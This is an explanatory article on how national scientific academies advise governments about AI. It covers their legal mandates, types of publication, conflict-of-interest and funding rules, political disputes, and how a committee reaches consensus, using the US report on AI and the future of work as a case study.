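# How national scientific academies advise governments on AI

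## National academies and how they come to advise governments on AI

A national academy of sciences is a self-governing body of scientists, formally recognised by the state, that elects its own members, honours research and gives advice. Most countries with large research systems have one. Governments have long consulted academies on matters such as radiation, vaccines and climate. In the past decade they have also begun to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will put people out of work, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it favours attackers or defenders in computer security. An academy usually brings together people who know the research, most of them unpaid volunteers with jobs elsewhere, and asks them what conclusions the research supports. It seldom tests AI systems itself.

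### Academies and the bodies they resemble

A learned society is an association of scholars that holds meetings, publishes journals and gives prizes. Many academies started as learned societies and still are. Four physicians founded the German academy, the Leopoldina, in 1652, and it still calls itself "a classic learned society" on its *Academy* page. In 2008 it also became Germany's national academy, which gave it the additional tasks of representing German science abroad and advising politicians and the public. These public tasks and the state's recognition distinguish a national academy from other learned societies.

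Think tanks also advise governments, but they rely mainly on their own paid analysts, need no state recognition and have no elected scientific members. Some openly argue for a political outlook.

A government chief scientist is a single official inside the government who can answer a minister's questions in confidence and on the same day. Chief scientists often draw on what academies have published.

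A government AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, tests AI models itself and mainly produces new measurements, whereas an academy panel mostly assesses measurements made by others.

Governments also appoint their own advisory committees, which are easy to mistake for academy panels. An American law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, provided for both. Section 5104 set up a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and let the Secretary of Commerce choose its members, with the academies able only to suggest names. Section 5105 referred a question about AI and jobs to the academies, which picked the panel themselves.

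### Five national forms

The United States has three academies that work as one institution, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and the academies for engineering (1964) and medicine (1970) followed under the same charter. The institution is private and nonprofit, but its charter obliges it to investigate and report on any scientific subject when a government department asks. It may recover its expenses but may not charge a fee.

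Experts don't have to be elected to an academy to help write its advice. According to the National Academies' mission statement, *Purpose*, thousands of experts volunteer for projects each year, and only some of them are elected members. The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) had ten members, four of whom belonged to one of the three academies.

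Britain's Royal Society is an independent fellowship and registered charity whose founding charters date from the 1660s. It has about 1,900 Fellows, according to its *Mission*, and they hold the title for life. Existing Fellows propose around 800 candidates, and the Society elects up to 109 people a year based on their science. It acts as the national academy, and its other work includes funding researchers and publishing journals.

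A joint conference of Germany's federal and state governments resolved in February 2008 to make the Leopoldina the national academy, and the appointment followed on 14 July. The Leopoldina is a self-governing registered association with about 1,700 members from more than 30 countries. The federal research ministry provides 80 per cent of its funding, and the state of Saxony-Anhalt, where it has its headquarters, provides the other 20 per cent. This gives it a standing budget, whereas the American academies raise most of their money for advice study by study, from a sponsor.

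The Council of Canadian Academies is only loosely a national academy, because it elects no scientists of its own. It is a nonprofit organisation that works with Canada's three national academies (for the arts and sciences, for engineering and for health) and appoints a panel of experts for each question. The panels assess the evidence and normally do not recommend policies. In 2022 one panel reported on how AI could affect the way scientists and engineers do research.

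The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body under the State Council, China's cabinet. Like the other academies, it elects academicians, but it also runs more than a hundred research institutes with salaried staff. One of these, the Institute of Automation in Beijing, develops AI models. The academy therefore builds the technology it advises on and is part of the government it advises.

### Four routes from a question to an academy

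A national academy can take up an AI question under a statute, an executive order or a contract with a government agency, or on its own initiative. The clearest examples of all four come from the United States.

Section 5105 of the 2021 defence act (reprinted in the National Academies' *Public Law 116-283*) directed the National Science Foundation, which funds much basic research, to contract with the academies for a study of AI's effects on the American workforce. The agency had 90 days to sign the contract, and the academies had two years from the date of the law to deliver findings and recommendations to four committees of Congress.

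The National Academies' report differed from what Congress had ordered in both timing and content. The act became law on 1 January 2021, so the report was due at the start of 2023. The committee held its only in-person meeting in March 2023, and *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024), the press release, is dated 21 November 2024. By then the public knew about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the question was much larger than it had been in 2021. Congress had also asked for recommendations, but the National Academies ended the study's statement of task with "It will not provide recommendations." Every academy study has such a statement, which sets out in writing the question that its committee must answer and may not go beyond.

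Congress continues to use this route. The National Academies' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* reproduces a section directing the head of the Coast Guard to seek an assessment of uncrewed and autonomous systems for watching the seas. Negotiators dropped two other academy studies from the same bill, one because the Department of Defense had already started its own inquiry.

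In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long list of instructions to federal agencies about AI. It gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity. The study had to examine how AI could increase biological risks, including through generative models (systems that produce new content) trained on biological data; what national security problems could follow from training such models on government-held data; and how AI could reduce biological risks. The order also called for recommendations, and the National Academies kept that requirement in the study's task. They limited the study to transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic.

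President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The study continued, and a list of releases in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* shows that the finished report was announced on 14 March 2025. An academy study can outlast the policy that prompted it, though its report may then go to officials who did not request it.

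An agency can also contract for a study without being ordered to. Before the 2021 act, the National Science Foundation had contracted with the National Academies to study how to govern computing research, including AI research. Congress called the agreement "a positive step" in the act. The study committee reported in 2022.

Even when a statute or an executive order requires a study, in practice an agency signs the contract and pays for it. The difference is who decided the study was needed. An agency that commissions a study on its own initiative can drop an awkward subject, but it cannot easily do so when Congress has set the subject and a deadline.

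An academy that wants to give advice on its own initiative, rather than at an agency's request, has to find other funding. In June 2026 the National Academies published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), a short work paid for by a family's philanthropic fund that supports quick responses to new scientific problems. No agency had to agree to the question first. The subject was moving fast, and the academies judged that it could not wait for a full study.

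Academies with a standing budget have more freedom to choose their topics. The Leopoldina chooses its own and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, will also take one up when the government or another organisation asks.

### What academies publish, and who is speaking

An academy text's standing depends heavily on its format. The first three descriptions below follow the National Academies' definitions. Other academies publish similar texts under other names.

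| Product | What it is | Whose view it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus study | A report on which a whole appointed committee agrees, after outside review. It usually contains findings (what the evidence shows), conclusions (what the committee infers) and recommendations (what someone should do). | The committee's and the institution's |
| Workshop proceedings | A record of the talks and discussions at an event. | Each speaker's own |
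| Rapid expert consultation | A short publication by a few named experts on a narrow topic, with a review by the institution but no policy recommendations. | The authors' |
| Policy briefing | A short explanation of a current issue for officials and legislators. | Varies by academy and by document |
| Public statement | A brief text in which an academy's president or council takes a position. | The institution's, if they issue it in the academy's name |

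Among the National Academies' recent AI publications, the reports on jobs and biosecurity represent the institution's position, while the one on cybersecurity represents the views of its three authors. The difference is easy to miss because they all appear under the same imprint. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), an article from the academies' own news office, presents them side by side.

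Terminology also causes confusion across borders. In Germany a "statement" is a long analysis by a working group, with recommendations or options for action, so it is much closer to an American consensus study than to a press statement. The Leopoldina's *Policy Advice in Germany* explains that statements reflect the academy's own positions, while its discussion papers are contributions by the people who sign them. The Leopoldina published a discussion paper on generative AI that covered propaganda, crime and users' control of their personal data, among other topics. The announcement on idw, a German science news service, accordingly credits the views to the named authors.

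Press releases can blur the line further. The academies headed their release on the jobs report "U.S. Should Build Capacity", although the committee had no mandate to recommend anything. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), the release on the cybersecurity consultation, opened with the statement that the baseline level of security across society "must rise", although the consultation's task excluded formal recommendations and policy advice. The consultation's three authors had used the same words. A ban on formal recommendations evidently still allows advice in the ordinary sense, and a minister's staff who see only the headline will probably take it as the academy's view.

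### Frontier models and capability evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, translate, program and analyse data, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. Many frontier models now work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, use other software and adjust to what they find.

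A definition that shifts over time works well enough in scientific discussion but badly in law, where an official must decide whether a rule applies to a particular model. One of the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 order later created a legal category of "covered frontier models". A model can therefore be at the frontier in the everyday sense but fall outside a legal category, or fall inside one without being at the frontier.

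A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators may instead have a specialist try to get the model to show a particular skill, such as finding a security flaw in a program, or run a trial in which some people attempt a task with the system's help and others without it.

Such a test measures ability, which is only part of risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), a paper from the technology company Cisco, sets out the usual three components of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Suppose that a model can write working code to break into a certain kind of server. The test's designers have identified a hazard, and the result is some evidence about frequency, since criminals cannot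 get an attack from a model that is unable to write it. But the test does not show whether criminals would find the model more convenient than their existing tools, how many such servers are still in use, or how much a break-in would harm the owners.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that there was no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI can do in cyber operations, and that these abilities were advancing faster than the methods for measuring them. When a government asks an academy how dangerous a model is, the answer will therefore rest partly on test results and partly on the panel's judgment about the people who might use it.

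## Independence from governments, funders and AI companies

People who call an academy independent may mean any of three things. An academy is independent of the government that asks for advice if officials cannot pick the panel or alter its answer. It is independent of its funders if their money does not depend on the panel's conclusions. And it is independent of the industry it assesses if the panel's members have no financial stake in the result.

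An academy can have one kind of independence without the others. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which sets out a research agenda for using machine learning where failures could hurt people, received no money from federal agencies. A foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for it, and two of the ten people who completed the study worked for IBM and Microsoft.

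### Does disinterest make advice trustworthy?

The usual argument for listening to an academy is that its authors gain nothing from the answer, so they report the evidence as they see it, and that a minister who cannot judge the evidence can therefore rely on them.

Most panel members are unpaid, and nobody rewards them for a particular conclusion, but AI specialists can still have a stake in the outcome through their grants, employers, shares and reputations. A computer scientist who has argued for ten years that language models cannot reason would lose face by agreeing in a report that they can. Any rule barring people with that sort of stake would exclude most of those who have thought hard about the question.

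Having nothing to gain removes one motive for distorting advice, but it does not make an adviser right. A panel with no ties to AI companies might know little about how those companies train their models. Competence alone is not enough either, because readers who cannot judge the science look at who wrote it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a worldwide network of academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine even a competent panel's report.

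Readers can judge whether advice is independent only if they know who employs and pays its authors. In a letter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), an American watchdog group, argued that the academies' credibility was "on shaky ground" because they failed to disclose members' potential conflicts of interest. The letter made 11 recommendations for stronger rules.

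The institution also has interests. When the National Academies (2025) announced a restructuring, their chief operating officer, Gregory Symmes, said the aim was to meet the "evolving needs of our government, philanthropic, and private-sector sponsors". An organisation that raises money study by study has a reason not to upset potential sponsors of the next one, even if every author on the current panel is disinterested.

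Despite these objections, a more modest argument still holds. Advice deserves more trust when nobody with a stake in the answer controlled it and outsiders can see who took part. The American rules aim roughly to meet both conditions.

### Section 15

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs committees that advise American federal agencies. It opens their meetings to the public and gives a federal official a role in running them. In 1997 an appeals court decision made academy committees subject to the act. According to *Federal Research*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, academy officials then asked Congress for relief from the act. Congress responded with *Public Law 105-153* (1997), which excluded academy committees from the act's definition of an advisory committee and set separate conditions for them, known as Section 15.

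Section 15 bars an agency from using an academy committee's advice if any federal agency or official actually managed or controlled the committee, or if the academy skipped the required steps. ORI's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997), a page from the federal research-integrity office, reproduces the main steps. The academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it has appointed or means to appoint, and let the public comment on the appointments, beforehand if practicable and otherwise immediately afterwards. It must also make its best efforts to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, balance the membership fairly, and ensure that the report reflects the academy's independent judgment. Sessions where a committee gathers evidence from outsiders are normally open to the public, but the committee may deliberate in private.

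These conditions have two weaknesses. First, the academy itself decides whether a conflict is unavoidable and whether a panel is balanced, so the law mostly guarantees that outsiders can see those decisions and complain about them. Second, Section 15 covers only committees that an academy creates under an agreement with a federal agency, so by its terms it did not apply to the machine-learning study, which had a private sponsor.

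The academies' internal rules fill much of that gap. The National Academies' older *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* exempted certain privately funded committees, but the current *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) lists no such exemption. The current policy applies to any committee that develops findings, conclusions or recommendations, but not to roundtables or workshop planning groups.

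### Conflict, bias and balance

The current policy defines a conflict of interest as financial. A person has one if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, partner or dependent child. A current tie to an organisation with such an interest also counts, whether it is a job, paid consulting, work as an expert witness, a board seat (even an unpaid one) or research funding with restrictions. Holdings worth less than $15,000 and diversified funds do not count, but income of any amount does.

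Someone with a conflict of interest may serve on a committee only if the academies cannot find another available person with the same expertise and no conflict. The academies must then disclose the conflict on their website when the committee forms, and again in the report.

A bias is a strongly held view, or a close association with a group that has taken a strong position. It does not disqualify anyone who is open to changing their mind, although the academies may also have to appoint someone with contrasting views. For example, they could appoint a researcher who has signed public letters predicting an AI catastrophe and put a sceptic on the same panel. By contrast, they would normally exclude a researcher with a large shareholding in an AI company from a study that could affect the company's value.

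Academies treat money and opinion differently because they can check a shareholding against a threshold, whereas nearly every expert has opinions. But an opinion can slant a report just as badly as a shareholding, and the only protection against that is a balanced panel.

The academies define balance broadly, to include disciplines, perspectives, age, geography and experience in different kinds of employment. The membership should also reflect the communities "that have a stake in the outcome". This is in tension with the conflict-of-interest rule, because the people with the largest stake in an AI study work for AI companies, and their salaries may be a reason to exclude them.

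Critics have long claimed that this arrangement favors industry. In an early review of academy panels, the consumer group CSPI found that at least 66 of 320 scientists had a record of pro-industry positions, while nine had close links to environmental or public-interest groups. CSPI is an advocacy group and classified the scientists itself, and most fit neither category. Still, its investigators relied on employment records, publications and court testimony, which the academies could also have checked. Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reported that the academies began changing their rules in 2017 after it emerged that committee members had not disclosed industry relationships.

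The 2025 policy requires much more disclosure. Members' relevant ties from the past five years must be made public when the committee forms and again in its report, along with anything they published in that period that took a position on a central issue.

Britain has no equivalent of Section 15. The Royal Society decides for itself who joins a working group and what they must declare, and British officials may use the resulting report regardless of who was in the group. The Society's code of conduct applies to all Fellows, whether or not they help to write advice, whereas the American conflict policy applies to people only while they sit on a committee.

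### Who paid for the AI studies

Federal agencies paid for the National Academies' reports on jobs and biosecurity, and private donors paid for two other recent AI studies. Open Philanthropy funded the machine-learning study and, according to Galvin, the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund funded the 2026 consultation on cybersecurity.

In *Science Needs Private Support*, Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended private funding by pointing to projects that no federal agency had requested. But donors have aims too. Open Philanthropy, for example, has spent heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI, so a sceptic could suspect it of paying for alarming conclusions.

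The academies try to limit sponsors' influence in several ways. Their reports state that the conclusions are not necessarily the sponsor's. A sponsor's employee may join a committee only if they bring unique expertise, have no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject, and would not even appear to compromise the committee's independence. The academies also control the question each study addresses. According to a guide for members of the National Academy of Engineering, a committee of the governing board of the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, must approve each statement of task. The committee often changes the proposed task and occasionally turns a study down.

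These rules make it hard for a donor to dictate an answer, but they do much less to limit donors' influence over which subjects get studied. If a foundation will pay for a study of AI safety but nobody will pay for one of AI in welfare offices, the academies may produce a sound report on AI safety and nothing on welfare offices.

### The lost contracts of 2025

The American academies' dependence on federal money became much more visible in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled grants and contracts across science. By May the academies had lost federal contracts worth $40 million, according to Chiang in GeneOnline. The total passed 50 contracts by the end of the year. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, set out the consequences:

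| National Research Council | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Total spending | $205 million (2024) | $189 million (2025) |

The total fell by 8 per cent, which understates the effect on advice. Spending on the Council's direct work, which includes staff pay and committee meetings, fell by 14 per cent, while money that it mainly passes on to others, for example as fellowships, grew by 12 per cent. Spending of money from the National Science Foundation fell by 27 per cent and from NASA by 20 per cent, while spending of money from the Department of Energy rose by 10 per cent. An academies spokesperson cautioned that yearly spending is a poor measure of cancelled awards, since many awards run for several years.

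The cancellations added to financial troubles the academies already had. *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025) reported deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, before President Trump returned to office.

There is less evidence about how the losses affected the choice of topics. The academies merged most of the work of five divisions into two centres, and Mervis (2025), in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm*, reported that they might close up to a fifth of their advisory boards. Fewer boards would probably propose fewer studies. The National Science Foundation, whose money shrank most, had paid for the jobs report and the earlier study on governing computing research. But the figures do not identify any AI study that the cuts prevented.

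The academies also appear to have adjusted to the new administration. FABBS, an association of behavioural and brain scientists, wrote in *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) that the leadership had "worked to reposition itself" early on in response to the administration's goals. *The National Academies are politically corrupted*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cited a report that staff had orders to remove terms such as "health equity" from finished or nearly finished texts. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current academy study, told Zhang that the leadership had tried to keep a low profile. He also said that staff shortages had affected privately funded work, so private funding does not fully protect a study from a dispute with the government.

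In 2025, however, the academies began a climate review on their own initiative. E&E News reported in *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* that the panel found even stronger evidence for the government's earlier conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger the public, contradicting a Department of Energy report. Several of the panel's 16 members had worked in the fossil fuel industry, which made the panel harder to dismiss as one-sided.

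In July 2026 President Trump told officials to consider suspending or debarring the academies, which would cut them off from federal contracts and grants. He objected to a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for judges. The academies produce the manual with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, and the same edition covers AI. The Center had dropped the chapter early in the year after Republican attorneys general objected to it, but the academies had kept it on their website. On 7 August the academies announced an independent review of how they had produced the chapter, and took it down in the meantime (National Academies, *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual*, 2026). They said the review concerned their procedures, not the validity of climate science.

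Concern about procedure may fully explain why the academies removed the chapter. But they had refused to remove it until their funding was at stake, so outsiders can't tell whether they acted on that concern or gave in to pressure. The dispute was still unresolved in late September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026).

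Critics of the academies have used the academies' own safeguards against them. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) describes a letter in which Republicans in Congress accused another climate panel of conflicts of interest, poor balance and reliance on donors with "progressive environmental leanings". Rules that let the public object to a panel can also be used by people who oppose its likely conclusions. An AI company or a hostile legislator could write a similar letter about an AI safety study with philanthropic funding.

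### Experts from AI companies

AI companies train the frontier models and know things about them that they do not publish. Without anyone from the industry, a panel may misjudge what the models can do or recommend something that engineers could not carry out. But panel members who work for AI companies have a financial interest in the technology they are judging.

The machine-learning committee risked its independence by including Robert Griffin of IBM and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft among its ten members. The other eight were nearly all from universities. The standing board that oversees the academies' computing work included employees of Microsoft and of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer, was one of the cybersecurity consultation's three authors.

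Whether a company employee has a conflict under the American policy depends on whether the panel's work would "directly and predictably" affect the company. Advice on whether an agency should buy a particular model would plainly affect the developer's income, but a research agenda for the whole field might help or hurt many companies in ways nobody could forecast. Broader questions therefore make it easier for company staff to serve without counting as conflicted, and most of the questions governments have put to academies about AI are broad.

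University researchers may also lack independence from AI companies, because many receive research money from them. The policy does not count this money as a conflict of interest if the company awarded it on merit and left the researcher free to publish. This rule protects scientists from direct orders, but they may still worry about whether the grant will be renewed.

The academies argue in their defence that members serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their employers, and that the other members would notice special pleading. This is more convincing when company staff make up two of ten members than when they make up half the panel. Governments can easily get the industry's opinion elsewhere. In March 2026 the White House announced the members of the president's council on science and technology. According to Scientific American, technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg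 of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle now lead it, and it has only one academic. An academy panel is therefore most useful when most of its members come from outside the industry.

A committee can also question company experts in an open session and then write its conclusions without them. The drawback is that the experts are not there to correct any technical mistakes in the draft.

### Elon Musk and the Royal Society

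The Royal Society elected Elon Musk a Fellow in 2018. Musk founded and runs xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Two scientists gave up their fellowships in protest at Musk's, and more than 3,400 scientists and academics signed an open letter by Stephen Curry, a biologist, about the Society's failure to act. The complaints included Musk's part in radical cuts to American research funding and Musk's attacks on public figures, including a British MP, according to Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also called for Musk's removal (Fortune, 2025).

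More than 150 Fellows of the Royal Society met on 3 March 2025 but reached no decision on Elon Musk. Later that month the Society decided against disciplinary action. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (2025) reported fears that expulsion "could do more harm than good" to science and to the academy. The argument resumed in January 2026, when the Society's new president, Paul Nurse, defended the decision in newspaper interviews.

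The dispute was about Musk's conduct and hardly touched on AI. A fellowship is an honour and does not come with a seat on panels judging frontier models, where Musk, as head of xAI, would have an obvious conflict of interest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, became a Fellow in the same year without any comparable protest. Having the head of an AI company as a Fellow therefore does not show that the Society's advice on AI is compromised.

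The more serious charge is that the Society was afraid to apply its own rules to a very powerful man. Defenders of its inaction treated the complaints as political. Curry replied in *A year of inaction* (2026) that the main issue was clear breaches of the code of conduct that all Fellows must follow. But expelling someone so closely tied to an American president would have looked political too, and an academy that seems to punish political opinions loses credibility with the people who hold them.

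The Society might have treated an obscure Fellow the same way. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk faces exile from 365-year-old Royal Society scientific institution* (2025), it had not expelled anyone for more than 150 years, and the last case involved fraud. This record suggests that the Society is reluctant to discipline any Fellow, but the reported worry about harm to the academy suggests that Musk's power also influenced its response.

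### Academies inside the Chinese state

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that also builds AI models, is not independent of government, funders or AI companies. The Chinese Academy of Engineering is also under the State Council.

There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. Scientists inside the state can see information that outsiders cannot, and officials may take a blunt warning more seriously in private than in a published report. Independent advice has little value if officials ignore it. Defenders can also point out that the American academies are funded largely by government, and the Leopoldina almost entirely.

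Public money and state control have different effects, however. The American academies publicly contradicted their government on climate in 2025, although they had already lost contracts and could expect to lose more. An academy under China's State Council would normally keep such a disagreement internal. Its private advice may be frank, but foreign readers never see it. When the academy publicly agrees with government policy, those readers cannot tell whether it was persuaded or told to agree.

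Readers abroad can still use the academy's work. If researchers at a Chinese institute publish a test of an AI model in enough detail, others can repeat it and check the result, regardless of who employs the researchers. A general statement that China's AI policy is sound is weak independent evidence. A public warning from the academy about a danger in the kind of model its own institutes build would be stronger, because neither the academy nor the government has an obvious reason to invent one.

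## How a committee reaches an agreed report

The rules on conflicts of interest and balance determine who sits on a committee. Its members then have to write a single report that they all accept.

### What consensus means

In an academy report, consensus means that every committee member accepts the text as a sound answer to the statement of task. The members agree on what the evidence supports, and if it supports very little, they can agree to write that.

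Committee members can reach consensus while believing different things. Suppose one economist privately expects AI to destroy a million American jobs and another expects it to destroy twenty million. Both can accept a sentence saying that the effect on employment is hard to forecast. The committee then has a consensus, but readers cannot tell how far apart the forecasts are.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive medicine, has 16 members and can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority. It can therefore overrule a few objectors, whereas an academy committee has to reword the passage, drop it or print a dissent. In practice the Task Force's votes were nearly always unanimous or lopsided, such as 15 to 1, according to *Should divided guideline panels publish minority views?* (2016), a blog post by someone who attended its meetings for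 four years. Members seemed to take a split as a sign that they were approaching the evidence wrongly.

A survey of experts collects their opinions separately and reports the distribution. It would include the views of two economists with different forecasts, but neither would have to answer the other's arguments.

Academy members are not supposed to trade concessions the way governments with different interests do when they approve a text line by line. If a member accepts a weak paragraph on wages in return for a strong one on education, neither paragraph reflects the evidence. Committees deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot check how often this happens.

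### From the statement of task to release

The academies divide a study into four stages, according to an account reprinted by the US environmental regulator (EPA, 2016): defining the study, choosing the committee, gathering evidence and drafting the report, and reviewing the draft.

Academy staff and board members work out the statement of task, cost and duration with the sponsor. The National Academies use the statement to decide what expertise and perspectives the committee needs, so its wording partly determines who is chosen.

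The committee hears from outsiders, usually in public, then deliberates and drafts the report in private. Privacy makes it easier for experts to abandon views they have defended in print, but it hides why the committee preferred some evidence to the rest. AI tools may help with the work, but the National Academies Press does not let them replace scholarly review or authorship.

When every author is satisfied with the draft, the academies send it and the statement of task to outside experts. Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products*, the reviewers comment in writing, and the academies remove the reviewers' names before passing the comments on, so a young researcher can safely tell a famous one that a chapter is wrong. The academies publish the names with the report but keep the comments confidential.

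Under the guidelines, reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. They also check that the committee answered the whole task without going beyond it, admitted gaps in the evidence, and identified any conclusion that rests mainly on value judgments or the members' collective opinion. The committee must address any recommendation to someone with the power to carry it out.

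The committee revises the draft and responds to the comments in writing. One or two other experts, called monitors, then judge whether the response is adequate. According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, a monitor can suggest more revisions or recommend sign-off, and the academies' Office of Peer Review decides. All the authors must approve the revised text. The sponsor cannot see it until then, when it is too late to ask for softer wording.

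The reviewers do not endorse the report or see the final draft. Their names on the opening pages show that the committee had to answer their criticisms, but some of them may still think the conclusions are wrong.

Committees may update a draft to keep up with fast-changing technology. After publication, the academies correct only minor factual errors, and they may start a new study if the science changes. They also promise not to remove reviewed reports from their websites, which seems to conflict with their taking down the disputed climate chapter in August 2026. The policy preserves a record of what each committee concluded, but an AI report can stay online unchanged long after its description of AI is out of date.

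### How often members dissent

A member who cannot accept part of a report may publish a dissent with it. The best-known case is the National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005). Most of the committee thought the data were too weak to support strong conclusions about gun policies, as the academies explained in their press release, *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates* (2004). One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, disagreed about right-to-carry laws, which make it easier to carry a concealed handgun legally. He thought the evidence showed that these laws reduced murders. The academies printed his dissent and the committee's reply as appendices. In the reply, the other members stressed that Wilson objected to part of one chapter and agreed with everything else.

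Dissenters sometimes reject a whole report, as a minority of the committee did with *Responsible Science* (1992), a report on research misconduct. They thought its tone was unfair to scientists and institutions and its definition of misconduct was vague. They also wanted more emphasis on how institutions should handle allegations.

Dissents are rare. In a 2011 opinion piece for National Review, John Lott counted two among 236 academy reports from the ten years before the firearms study. That total looks small for ten years of academy publishing, so he may have counted only some kinds of report. He also had a stake in the argument, because the firearms committee had questioned his research.

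Lott blamed social pressure for the rarity of dissents, arguing that serving on a panel brings prestige and that members who refuse to sign do not get invited back. The low count alone does not establish this, because dissents would also be rare if members usually persuaded one another or kept rewording a disputed sentence until nobody objected.

### *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*

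The study of AI and jobs that Congress ordered in January 2021 shows how the procedure works when the subject keeps changing. The table lists the committee's meeting dates, as given by the National Academies, alongside the dates of some well-known AI releases.

| Date | The study | AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | The law ordering the study takes effect | OpenAI presents DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions |
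| July to September 2022 | Outside experts brief the committee at three meetings | Stable Diffusion, a free image generator |
| 7 December 2022 | Last outside briefing | ChatGPT (30 November) |
| 17 March 2023 | The committee meets in person to discuss ideas for the report | GPT-4 (14 March) |
| May to October 2023 | Four closed meetings to draft the report | Llama 2, a language model that others can download and adapt |
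| October 2023 to November 2024 | Review, revision and editing | Gemini (December 2023); o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering (September 2024) |
| 21 November 2024 | Release | |

The committee heard its last outside speakers a week after ChatGPT appeared, when hardly anyone had studied its effects on work. However, the committee's members included leading AI researchers and could follow later events themselves.

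The committee's meetings took up a fairly small part of the four years. Eighteen months passed between the law and the first listed briefing, and thirteen between the last drafting meeting and the release. Some members probably kept arguing by email during those thirteen months, but a sponsor who wants faster advice would still save more time by speeding up contracting and review than by hurrying the deliberations.

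The *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), the part of the defence act that ordered the study, required the academies to consult a wide range of stakeholders. The National Academies list eleven speakers, mostly from universities and technology organisations, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and the economist Daron Acemoglu. No trade union sent a speaker, so the committee heard much more from people who build or study AI than from those whose jobs it might change.

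Several people involved in the outside review had ties to the committee. Of the nine reviewers the National Academies named, Clark and two others had already briefed it. Acemoglu was one of two monitors who helped judge whether the committee had answered its reviewers' criticisms, and the published report twice cites an article that Acemoglu had written with David Autor, a committee member. It would be hard to find a leading expert on AI and jobs with no such ties, and Acemoglu was publicly more sceptical than many economists about how far AI would raise productivity. The other monitor, Elsa Garmire, came from engineering. But the case shows that outside reviewers can be formally independent of a committee and still belong to the same small group of experts.

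#### Writing about a moving subject

The committee knew how badly such a report could age. In the new introduction, the National Academies admitted that the report's 2017 predecessor had underestimated language models and predicted driverless cars too soon.

The National Academies committee kept updating its draft. It mentions Gemini in the concluding chapter, although Google released Gemini two months after the last drafting meeting. The chapter describes GPT-4 and Gemini as products of the past year, which suggests that the committee wrote the passage in early 2024. Other parts are older, such as the workforce chapter, which cites employment figures from April 2023. The second of the report's eleven findings lists incorrect reasoning as a weakness of AI systems. By the time the report appeared, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which reasoned better than earlier models, and later models have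 improved much further.

More importantly, the committee tried to write conclusions that would survive new releases. It declined to predict one future, called for "wide error bands" around any forecast, and described three scenarios in the National Academies' summary:

- AI takes over more of the work of middle-skilled employees and raises the demand for elite experts, which widens the gap between them.
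- AI outperforms people at nearly everything, and human labour loses much of its value. The committee thought this unlikely in the near future.
- AI helps people with less training to do expert work, so that ordinary workers' skills become more valuable. The committee considered this scenario more speculative.

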